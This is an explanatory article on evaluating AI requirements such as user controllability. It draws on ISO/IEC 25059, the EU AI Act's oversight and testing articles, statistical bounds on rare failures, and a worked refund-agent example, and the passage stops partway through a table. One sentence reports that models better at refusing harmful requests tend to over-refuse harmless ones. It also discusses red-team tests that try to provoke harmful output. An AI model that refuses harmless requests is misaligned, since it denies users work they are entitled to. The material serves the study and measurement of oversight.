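# Quantitative and qualitative requirements for AI systems: how to evaluate properties such as user controllability

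## Requirements in numbers, requirements in words, and user controllability

A requirement is a condition that a product has to meet, set by a buyer in a contract, by legislators in law, or by the developer before building. Some requirements for AI systems contain a number, such as "The system misclassifies at most 2% of cases." To check this, an evaluator runs the system on cases with known answers and compares the share of mistakes with 2%. The requirement "The user can intervene in time" contains no number, so someone first has to decide what counts as intervening and how much time there is.

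The misclassification rule is a quantitative requirement because an evaluator checks it by comparing a measured value with a stated number. The rule about intervening is a qualitative requirement. It is stated in words, so someone has to judge from evidence whether the system fulfils it. That evidence can include measurements. An evaluator checking whether a user can intervene in time will probably time the stop command, perhaps hundreds of times, but no single measured value is enough to decide whether the system meets the requirement.

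### Requirement, measure, threshold and acceptance criterion

The 2% example shows the differences between these four terms, which people often use interchangeably. The requirement is the whole condition. The measure is the quantity the evaluator determines, here the number of misclassified cases divided by the number tested. The threshold is 2%. The acceptance criterion is the condition, fixed before testing, under which the requirement counts as met. Besides the threshold, it must specify which cases to test, how many, and what allowance to make for chance.

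Suppose the system gets 17 of 1,000 randomly drawn cases wrong, an error rate of 1.7%. If the acceptance criterion was "at most 20 errors in 1,000 cases", the system passes. But with a sample of this size, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1% to 2.7%. A more cautious evaluator might have required the whole interval to lie below 2%, in which case the system fails. The requirement, the measure and the threshold are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who chooses between the two criteria after seeing the 17 errors is in effect choosing whether the system passes.

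A qualitative requirement has no threshold of its own, but it can have an acceptance criterion. An evaluator can write down beforehand which situations a user must be able to handle, what evidence will be considered and who will judge it.

### The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059

The wording about intervening in time is slightly shortened from ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard sets out a quality model for AI systems, which is a structured list of the properties that together make up a product's quality. The model extends an older family of software standards called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation).

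The SQuaRE family is structured as a tree, and *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) explains it by following one branch. The product quality model divides into characteristics such as reliability, which divide into sub-characteristics such as maturity. Each sub-characteristic is turned into a number by a formula called a quality measure. One measure of maturity is the mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. Software that runs for 1,000 hours and fails four times scores 250 hours. To set a quantitative requirement with this measure, one only has to choose a number of hours.

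ISO/IEC intends the model to give buyers, developers and evaluators shared terms for the same properties, and to serve as a checklist that a team can use to find what its own requirements have missed. The model defines user controllability and other properties but does not set how much of any property is enough. User controllability becomes a requirement when a buyer, a regulator or a developer writes that a particular system must have it.

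The ISO/IEC standard defines user controllability by how far users are able to step in, both "appropriately" and "in a timely manner", while an AI system is working. It separately defines intervenability as the degree to which an operator can intervene in a timely manner "to prevent harm or hazard". The definition of user controllability doesn't specify a purpose, so it also covers interventions unrelated to danger, such as changing an instruction halfway through a task.

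ISO/IEC also classifies user controllability as a sub-characteristic of usability, but puts intervenability under security. *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) shows this in a table of the new entries. The split makes some sense, because an industrial robot with a good emergency stop, but no way for the worker beside it to adjust what it is doing, has high intervenability and poor user controllability. According to ISO/IEC, intervenability mainly requires that people can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one, which neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The extent of intervenability depends on the scenarios in which people may use the system.

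In 2019 Kuwajima and Ishikawa compared SQuaRE with the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group had written for the European Commission, and found that SQuaRE did not cover some of the guidelines' concerns, including human oversight. They proposed widening usability into "collaboratability", with controllability and explainability as new entries under it. They reasoned that people used to operate software by giving it commands, but now let autonomous systems act on their own and expect to keep them under control. ISO/IEC kept usability as the heading and added user controllability under it.

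Both definitions open with "degree to which", which implies that one system can have more user controllability than another, and that a new version can have less than the old one. But ISO/IEC gives no unit or formula for measuring this degree. The scale might be only ordinal, meaning that it ranks levels (poor, fair, good) without fixing how far apart they are. The same standard also defines functional correctness as a degree, but evaluators can use error rates for that, and ISO/IEC refers them to a separate specification with measures for classification models. For user controllability, it refers them only to a more general description of controllability.

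ISO/IEC leaves two words in the definition of user controllability open to interpretation, "timely" and "appropriately". "Timely" only has meaning relative to an event. For intervenability, that event is the harm, which the operator has to act before. The definition of user controllability doesn't specify an event. Ten seconds may be ample for someone correcting a draft letter but too long for someone in a self-driving car. "Appropriately" is even less specific. It could refer to the kind of intervention (such as a pause when a full shutdown would do damage), to the authority of the person intervening, or to whether intervening was a good idea at all. The last reading matters because few people would call a system well controlled if any user could switch off any safeguard at any moment, even though such a system allows a great deal of intervention.

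Natale noted in 2022 that the matching quality measures were a topic for another standard. ISO/IEC TS 25058, a companion document on evaluation, followed in 2024. ISO/IEC has begun a new edition of it, which is meant to include a set of measures for the quality model.

### The second edition

ISO/IEC is also revising the quality model. The draft, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulates as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps both 2023 definitions word for word. It lists four main changes: two alignments with newer versions of the parent standards, a new quality model for AI services, and a new entry for environmental sustainability. None directly concerns human intervention.

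The first alignment renames usability "interaction capability" and lists user controllability under it. Intervenability stays under security, which is a little odd. The parent standard has added a safety characteristic, with entries such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning", and intervenability would seem to belong there because its purpose is to prevent harm.

The draft's new vocabulary is more useful to an evaluator. The 2023 explanation of user controllability already allowed the intervening party to be "a human or another external agent", which fits awkwardly with the word "user" in the definition. The draft calls this party the controller and defines it as an authorized human or other external agent that performs a control. The word "authorized" is new and makes "appropriately" a bit more specific. A controller acts on control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can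 apply a control, such as a switch or a function that receives a stop command. The draft calls taking over a set of control points the "engagement of control", which can include a confirmation that control has passed to the controller. In the draft, control consists of comparing the system's actual output with the expected output and correcting it when the two differ. A person who has a stop button but cannot see the output therefore does not have control in this sense. The draft refers to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability, for the details.

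These additions help specify what an evaluator should look at, but they provide no unit of measurement and leave "timely" as open to interpretation as before.

National standards bodies voted on the draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it at the stage "close of voting", with a note that it will replace the 2023 edition. By September arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software quality reference site, described it as a final draft, a label that ISO's June listing did not use. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date of the European version. The 2023 edition remains valid until the new one appears, and the draft wording can still change. At least one correction is needed, because the note beneath the definition of control is a misplaced sentence about social sustainability.

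### Both kinds of requirement in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets legally binding requirements in both numbers and words. Its strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain systems connected with products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

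Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring numbers. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, and according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. "Prior defined" means that the provider sets the acceptance criterion before running the test. The article doesn't define "probabilistic", but the natural reading is a limit on how often something may go wrong, like the 2% above. The Act sets no such limit, so in practice the provider will have to choose one. The article also requires, in words, that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify a scale or who should judge.

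The pattern is similar for accuracy, the property people most readily associate with numbers. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system needs an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider has to declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A buyer will therefore find a figure in the instructions, but deciding whether it is high enough still requires a judgement about what is appropriate.

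Human oversight is the subject of Article 14, and there the legislators relied on words almost entirely. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, as the European Commission's *Article 14* puts it, and the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The fourth paragraph is more concrete. It lists what the system must enable an overseer, the person assigned to watch it and intervene when needed, to do "as appropriate and proportionate":

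- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

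The last two abilities are close to what ISO/IEC means by user controllability and intervenability. The other three concern what the overseer knows and notices. An overseer who lacks them is unlikely to intervene appropriately, even if the controls work well.

Article 14 contains one numerical requirement. When a remote biometric identification system produces a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two people have separately verified it, with an exception for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The two people must also have "the necessary competence, training and authority", so checking compliance takes judgment as well as counting.

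Testing under Article 9 must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in its section of the Act, including Article 14. Read literally, this means a provider needs a metric and a threshold for effective oversight, but the Act supplies neither. A milder reading is that thresholds apply only where a suitable metric exists, and that providers may show compliance with the other requirements in other ways. This reading seems more workable, but the wording of the two articles does not settle which is correct. The Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the question.

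None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, delayed Articles 9, 14 and 15 without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. Under the earlier timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason the European Union gave for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late.

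## Deciding whether a requirement can carry a number

On the milder reading of the AI Act, a provider needs a threshold only where a suitable metric exists. To decide whether one does, an evaluator can ask six questions, each about a different reason why a numerical requirement may not work. The reason matters because the remedies differ. If the right threshold depends on the setting, describing the setting may be enough, but a better description doesn't help if the failure being tested for is too rare to observe.

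User controllability raises all six problems to some degree. But some parts of it, such as the delay between a stop command and the actual stop, are easy to measure, so it makes sense to ask the questions about each part separately.

### Does the threshold depend on the setting?

ISO/IEC TS 25058, the companion guidance to the quality model, sets no thresholds. The introduction to its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), explains that exact measurements and thresholds "vary depending on the nature of each system". ISO/IEC leaves these choices to people who know the setting. For example, it wants developers to work with business users to define a classifier's cut-off, which is the score above which the classifier answers yes.

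The setting can change the measured value as well as the threshold. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a system that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, but 86% on a test with 900 dogs and 100 cats. The same system would therefore pass a 90% requirement on the first test and fail it on the second. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about three dogs to four cats, its accuracy would be 90.7%.

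A number can therefore work if the requirement also describes the setting, including who uses the system, for which tasks and how often each situation occurs. Describing the setting is harder for a developer who sells one product to many different customers, but that developer can publish measured values for several typical settings and let each customer choose a threshold.

### Is the failure too rare to observe?

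Suppose a stop command has to work at least 99% of the time, and it works in every one of n trials. To see what this shows, let p be the true success rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, the evaluator can rule out p with the conventional 95% confidence. The lowest rate that remains possible is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05, so the evaluator has shown a success rate of at least

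p = 0.05^(1/n).

Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln p. Showing 90% takes 29 trials without a failure, showing 99% takes 299, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A test with 20 drivers, a common size in the car industry, can show 86% at best. The 95% confidence level means that a system below the bound would pass every trial less than 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the requirement.

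The bound holds only if there are no failures. With one failure, showing 99% takes 473 trials instead of 299. An evaluator who sees a failure in trial 200 and starts counting again has not shown 99%, so the acceptance criterion should fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. AdvBench, a public test set, contains 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, its true rate of harmful output on such prompts is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. That result is useful if the requirement is 1%, but it is weak evidence that a model meets a requirement of below 0.1%, because a model with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

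Even these figures are too optimistic when the trials resemble one another. In Kaur's example, a test set has 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between the results within each group. This reduces the effective number of trials by a factor of 3.4, so 299 trials count as roughly 88 independent ones and support a claim of about 97% instead of 99%. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run only one independent trial. If the test cases don't resemble real use, a test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in use, however many trials it included.

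For user controllability, the effort each trial takes matters most. A script can send 2,995 stop commands to a system overnight. Finding 299 overseers and putting each through a realistic emergency is much harder. A second run with the same overseer is not an independent trial, because someone who has been through one emergency will expect the next. A requirement of 99.9% is therefore realistic for the stop function. For the overseers, 90% is feasible, but 99% is probably out of reach for most developers.

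*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 0.05 when t ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁹, that is about 3×10⁹ failure-free hours, which a single copy of the system would need about 340,000 years to accumulate.

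Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts:

- Reliability growth models extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already found and fixed. For one experimental program, the model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.
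- Developers can have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This produces extreme reliability only if the versions fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In their analysis, an observer who has no prior knowledge of a system and sees it run for some time without failure should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run that long again without failure. An observer who wants even odds of 10⁹ more hours therefore has to watch 10⁹ hours first, or already have strong reasons to trust the system. Evidence about the design and the way the developer works can supply some of those reasons, but they found that even the combined evidence fell short of the most extreme requirements.

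The requirement is still a sensible aim for a single system. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a one in ten chance that such a failure happens at all in 30 years. The difficulty is showing that the system meets the requirement. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct.

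Mathematical analysis can also reduce the number of trials needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random tests with symbolic reasoning, which works out a program's behaviour for whole groups of inputs at once. The combination is most useful when failures are rare but concentrated among certain inputs. It will probably help less with large neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to analyse symbolically.

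### Does the measure capture the property?

A stop delay of 0.4 seconds is a precise figure, but it describes only a part of user controllability. It is a proxy measure, a quantity that an evaluator measures in place of the property that matters. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the property it is meant to capture. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence for it, which an evaluator can apply to the stop delay:

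- Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole property or only the part that is easy to measure. The stop delay leaves out whether the overseer notices that something is wrong, and whether stopping is the right response.
- Criterion validity concerns whether the score is related to an outcome that matters. Systems with shorter delays should turn out to cause less harm when something goes wrong.
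- Convergent and discriminant evidence concerns whether the score agrees with other measures of the same property and differs from measures of other properties. If the stop delay merely reflects how fast the computer is, it says little about control.

AI evaluations often do poorly on such checks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models similarly, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Correlations between rankings were frequently near zero or negative for benchmarks on bias, on refusing harmful requests and on detecting unsafe content.

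One of the benchmarks, BBQ, shows how this can happen. It includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

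The scoring method also had a large influence. Using the same format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than being about the same property did. An evaluator who measures user controllability only through questionnaires, or only through timed exercises, could likewise get results that reflect the method more than the controllability.

Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a safety property may have several dimensions. User controllability seems likely to have several. A system can have an excellent stop function and no way to undo anything, so tests of stopping and undoing may well rank systems differently. If they do, reporting both results is better than merging them into one score.

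Many benchmarks also lack a clear definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of those benchmarks had a contested definition or none, and that the developers of slightly under half had published no justification or evidence of construct validity. It concludes that this makes many benchmarks largely useless. Kaur argues more mildly that a test supports some claims and not others, and that the tester should state which. Kaur's view seems right for stop delays, which are good evidence about stopping as long as nobody presents them as a score for user controllability.

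A valid measure also tends to lose its validity when people make it a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a company rewards its engineers for shortening a warehouse robot's stop delay, and the software records the delay as the time until the screen shows "stopped". The engineers could make the message appear sooner, while the robot is still moving. Measuring at the robot's arm instead of the screen prevents this particular trick. Keeping some test situations secret from the developer also helps, and Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such test sets.

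### Is the scale only ordinal, and is more always better?

Some properties can be ranked but not measured in units. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the validity of studies as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". This scale is only ordinal, and calculations with such levels easily mislead. For example, one "reasonable" and one "insufficient" study don't average out to two "proceed with caution" studies.

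A requirement can still set a minimum level on an ordinal scale, but only if each level has a description that different evaluators would apply in the same way. In that rubric, a study rated "reasonable" on construct validity has to define its subject precisely and address alternative explanations for its results, among other things. An evaluator can describe levels of user controllability similarly, for example by listing what an overseer can correct at each level.

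A threshold such as "at least 95%" also makes sense only if more is better, which is not true of chatbot refusals. Desai and colleagues found that models that score better on refusing harmful requests tend to score worse on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). A model that refuses everything would meet a requirement that sets only a minimum refusal rate.

A minimum or maximum number of interventions doesn't make much sense as a requirement, because the same count can have different causes. If an overseer rarely overrides a system, the system may be very good, or the overseer may have stopped paying attention. Frequent overrides could mean a bad system or a nervous overseer. Two separate limits might make more sense, one on necessary interventions that the overseer missed and one on needless interventions. Someone then has to judge in each case whether an intervention was necessary,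 so the numbers depend on a qualitative judgement.

### Does the property belong to the person and the system together?

Even the reliability of ordinary software depends on where people use it. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody could yet predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Kaur similarly notes that an AI model's rate of harmful output depends on the model and on who tries to provoke the harm, how they try and how strictly someone scores the results.

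The dependence is stronger for user controllability, because the person is part of what the evaluator measures. An overseer watching one warehouse robot may stop it within three seconds of a fault. The same overseer watching ten robots of the same model may need a minute, or miss the fault altogether. A figure for how often people stop a faulty robot in time therefore applies to a particular combination of people, training, workload and machine.

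Developers can still give figures for the machine alone, such as how long it takes to stop. The deployer needs tests with its own staff, or at least with similar people under similar conditions, and has to repeat them if staffing or workload changes much.

### Does the word contain a value judgement?

A requirement that contains "appropriately", "acceptable" or "proportionate" calls for a judgement about what is good enough, and for whom. Measurements can inform that judgement but can't replace it.

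Wiesbrock gives an example in which an overall figure hides such a judgement. A train system may miss a person on the tracks in at most one of 10⁸ cases. It misses people with light skin in one of 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin in two of 10⁸. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 10⁸, so the system meets the requirement even though people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. The requirement is still quantitative, but the developer could not have derived the decision to apply it to each group from test results.

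Even the number of trials needed depends on a value judgment. Kaur calculates it from how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator wants to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and considers both equally likely before testing. The regulator needs 138 trials without a failure if a wrong release is twice as bad as a needless delay, and 915 if it is a hundred times as bad.

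The definition of user controllability includes the word "appropriately", so an evaluator has to find out who is entitled to decide what is appropriate. This could be the deployer, a regulator or the people the system affects. The decision and the reasons for it should be written down before the tests begin, for the same reason as the acceptance criterion.

### The case for quantifying every quality

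The software consultant Tom Gilb has argued for decades that every quality that matters can and should have a number. In his method, a requirement needs a scale that defines the unit, a procedure for measuring it and a target level. For example, the requirement that a robot be controllable might become "at least 90% of trained overseers halt the robot within five seconds of a warning".

Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, argue that requirements for AI such as "the application must be reliable" "ring hollow" because, without a precise definition, people can check them only subjectively. They want quality models for AI to be as quantitative as possible, and more so than SQuaRE. They add that developers already judge AI algorithms by numerical metrics, so it would be strange for the requirements to have none. They accept that thresholds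 depend on the goals of the people involved, but suggest that measurements can help to set them. For a diagnostic system, one could measure the accuracy of a group of doctors and require the system to at least match it.

To deal with the dependence on the setting, Wiesbrock proposes that the customer and the developer describe the situations that can occur where the system will operate and how probable each one is. They attach numerical targets to this description, which serves as the requirements document, and the tester draws test cases from it at random.

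Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat all other risks numerically. They also say that choosing the measure requires judgement. Failures per hour suit a system that constantly controls something dangerous, whereas an emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, needs a probability of failure per demand.

Requirements do need definitions, as the objection to undefined words shows. A contract that says only "the user can appropriately intervene" is likely to cause a dispute. But a definition doesn't have to include a threshold. An evaluator can check whether an overseer is able to cancel an order after the robot has started on it, without calculating anything. Some vagueness will remain in any case. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter on software safety, notes that what software is "intended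 to do" is an informal notion and has to stay partly so.

Wiesbrock's method makes test results much more meaningful, but each test case needs a clear pass or fail, so someone has to decide what passes when a requirement says "appropriately". Showing that failures are rare also still takes many tests. By the zero-failure bound, showing a failure rate of at most one in 10⁸ takes about 300 million test cases with no failures, and a separate limit for each group requires that many per group.

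ISO/IEC is moving some way towards quantification. The next edition of ISO/IEC 25058 is to contain the set of quality measures. Its working title is "Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems", and ISO/IEC reports that a working group has prepared a draft. A standard measure for user controllability would make results easier to compare, although buyers and regulators would probably still have to choose their own thresholds.

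### Two working compromises

Engineers in other fields have long had to combine numbers with judgement. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, treats two kinds of failure differently. Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from experience with many identical parts. The standard sets numerical limits on these failures at four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous operation, the limit on dangerous failures ranges from 10⁻⁵ per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ per hour at level 4.

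Systematic faults are mistakes in specification or design, including all software bugs. The standard addresses them by ranking development and testing techniques by how strongly it recommends them at each level. Developers are expected to use more of the demanding techniques at stricter levels. This is a sensible response to the limits of testing, since showing a failure rate of even 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years with one copy of the system.

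The weakness of this compromise is that a developer who follows the rankings has good evidence of careful work but no failure rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the people who rely on IEC 61508 had not agreed on what reliability a developer may claim after using the recommended techniques. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* also points out that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at level 4 but elsewhere states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

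The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use, takes a simpler approach. Organizations choose metrics for their most significant risks first, and document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. This distinction helps an evaluator because "will not" may mean that a test was too expensive, which a buyer can challenge, while "cannot" needs a technical explanation. In an entry for user controllability, a developer could state that it cannot measure how often future overseers will notice a fault, and describe the trials with staff that it ran instead. This record wouldn't show that the system is controllable enough, but it would make it harder to leave controllability out just because it has no number.

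The table below matches each reason to a suitable kind of evaluation. If several reasons apply to one requirement, the evaluator needs several kinds of evaluation.

| Why a number may fail | Example from user controllability | Suitable kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold depends on the setting | Ten seconds is enough for a draft letter but not for a car | Set a threshold for each setting and test with cases in realistic proportions |
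| The failure is too rare to observe | The stop function fails once in 10⁹ hours | Report the bound that the tests support, and add design analysis and independent safeguards |
| The measure misses part of the property | A short stop delay, but nobody notices the fault | Use several measures, check them against real outcomes and judge what they leave out |
| The scale is only ordinal | Control is "poor", "fair" or "good" | Describe each level and require a minimum level |
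| More is not always better | Overseers override the system very often | Set separate limits for missed and needless interventions, and review individual cases |
| The property belongs to person and system together | One overseer watches ten robots instead of one | Measure the machine alone, then run trials with representative people and workloads |
| The word contains a value judgement | Whether an intervention is "appropriate" | Have the people entitled to decide set criteria and record their reasons before testing |

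## Writing a qualitative requirement so that it can be failed

The requirement "the user can intervene in time" is too vague to test, because a developer can point to a stop button as evidence that the system meets it, while a critic can point to a user who pressed the button too late. An evaluator therefore has to break the requirement down into statements that evidence could contradict. A statement is still too vague if nobody can describe, before any testing, a result that would make the system fail.

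### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and issues the refund without anyone's approval. The shop then has 10 minutes to cancel the payment before the money goes to the customer.

One overseer is on duty at a time. The overseer can pause the agent, cancel a payment during its 10-minute cancellation window, or reverse a refund later by reclaiming the money from the customer, which is slower and doesn't always work. In a busy hour the agent issues 120 refunds, one every 30 seconds, while the overseer also answers customers' emails. About 20 payments can then be cancelled at any moment.

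### Softgoals

In the 1990s the computer scientists John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and colleagues developed a method for handling "softgoals", which are goals with no clear-cut criterion. An ordinary goal, such as cancelling a particular payment, is either achieved or not, while a softgoal counts as "satisficed" when there is enough evidence for it and little against it. The word comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

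In this method, engineers draw a softgoal as a tree. They divide it into more specific goals, add the design choices they are considering, and mark whether each choice makes, helps, hurts or breaks a goal, or has an unknown effect. For the refund agent, "the user can intervene in time" divides into noticing a wrong refund, choosing a suitable action and completing it before the money is gone. An alert for refunds above 100 euros helps with noticing. An alert for every refund probably hurts, because an overseer who gets 120 alerts an hour will soon stop reading them. Holding payments for 30 minutes instead of 10 helps the overseer but hurts the separate softgoal of getting customers their money quickly.

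Dividing a property into named parts may also help people think of requirements. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) recommends splitting vague qualities such as human oversight into dimensions and using the names of those dimensions in interviews and design workshops. It cites an experiment on sustainability in which participants given a vocabulary for the subject came up with more concrete requirements than a control group. Staff at the shop asked separately about noticing, choosing and acting will probably also mention more faults than staff asked about "control".

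The tree usefully keeps unfavourable evidence visible next to favourable evidence. But it doesn't define how much evidence is enough, so two evaluators could agree on every branch and still disagree about the result.

### Fit criteria

Suzanne and James Robertson, two requirements consultants, attach a fit criterion to every requirement, a condition precise enough for a tester to decide whether a product fits the requirement. They keep the requirement's original wording and the reason for it above the criterion, so a tester can notice when a product meets the criterion but misses the purpose. If the requirement describes something the system does, such as recording each refund, the criterion can be a yes or no. Criteria for qualities usually use a scale. For "the system should be usable", Maalej and colleagues suggest specifying the time a user needs for a task, the number of interactions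 or a satisfaction score.

Tom Gilb, who wants every quality to have a number, records the worst acceptable level, the target, and what existing systems achieve on each scale. For the refund agent, the scale could be the share of wrong refunds that the overseer cancels within 10 minutes. The shop might set 80% as the worst acceptable level and 90% as the target, and note that its staff caught 85% when they issued refunds by hand. A result of 84% then means that the shop can use the agent but should improve it. If 90% were the only threshold, results of 84% and 20% would both count as failures.

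Fit criteria work less well for "appropriately". A judgement by people who know the work is probably a better criterion than a count of how often the overseer chose the action listed in a manual, because the manual may be wrong for the case at hand.

### Quality scenarios

Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman, who worked on software architecture at Carnegie Mellon University, describe a quality by means of a specific event. Their quality scenarios have six parts, and the refund agent's most expensive fault could be written like this:

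- Source: a faulty software update.
- Event: the agent starts refunding orders twice.
- Part of the system affected: the agent and its connection to the payment service.
- Setting: a busy hour, with one overseer who is also answering emails.
- Response: the overseer pauses the agent.
- Response measure: the agent has issued fewer than ten duplicates by then.

The result can depend on the setting. Maalej and colleagues describe a Google model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was highly accurate in the laboratory but less accurate in Thai hospitals, where about 20% of the images fell short of the quality its developers had assumed. The system also disrupted the nurses' work. A scenario that specified images taken by nurses during an ordinary clinic day might have revealed both problems earlier.

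The most important part of an overseer's setting is usually the workload. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists fair working conditions and sufficient time for review among its measures for effective oversight. If a requirement doesn't specify the workload, the developer can test with a rested person who has nothing else to do.

Scenarios cover only the events that somebody thought of, which is a reason to draw the softgoal tree first. The tree helps to find the parts of a property, a scenario turns each part into a situation, and the scenario's response measure serves as the fit criterion.

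### Four ways to verify a requirement

Systems engineers commonly distinguish four methods of verification:

- Inspection means examining the product or its documents, for example by reading the overseer's written instructions.
- Analysis means reasoning or calculating from the design. An engineer could check the access rights to find out whether a paused agent can still reach the payment service.
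- Demonstration means operating the system to show that it can do something, without detailed measurements.
- Test means operating the system under controlled conditions and recording data to compare with the acceptance criterion.

Writing the verification method next to each requirement exposes requirements that nobody knows how to check. It also prevents people from substituting a weak method for a strong one. For example, a salesperson who pauses the agent once in front of a buyer shows that pausing is possible, but not how often it fails or how long it takes on a busy day.

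### Eight statements for the refund agent

The table below replaces "the user can intervene in time" with eight statements. Each specifies a fault, a workload, a person or system, an action and a deadline. A "busy hour" has 120 refunds and an overseer who is also answering emails. The third column contains the acceptance criterion.

| | Fault and workload | Who does what, and by when | Number? | Verification |
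|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent refunds a wrong amount in a busy hour | The overseer cancels the payment within its 10 minutes, in at least 27 of 30 staged cases | Yes | Test |
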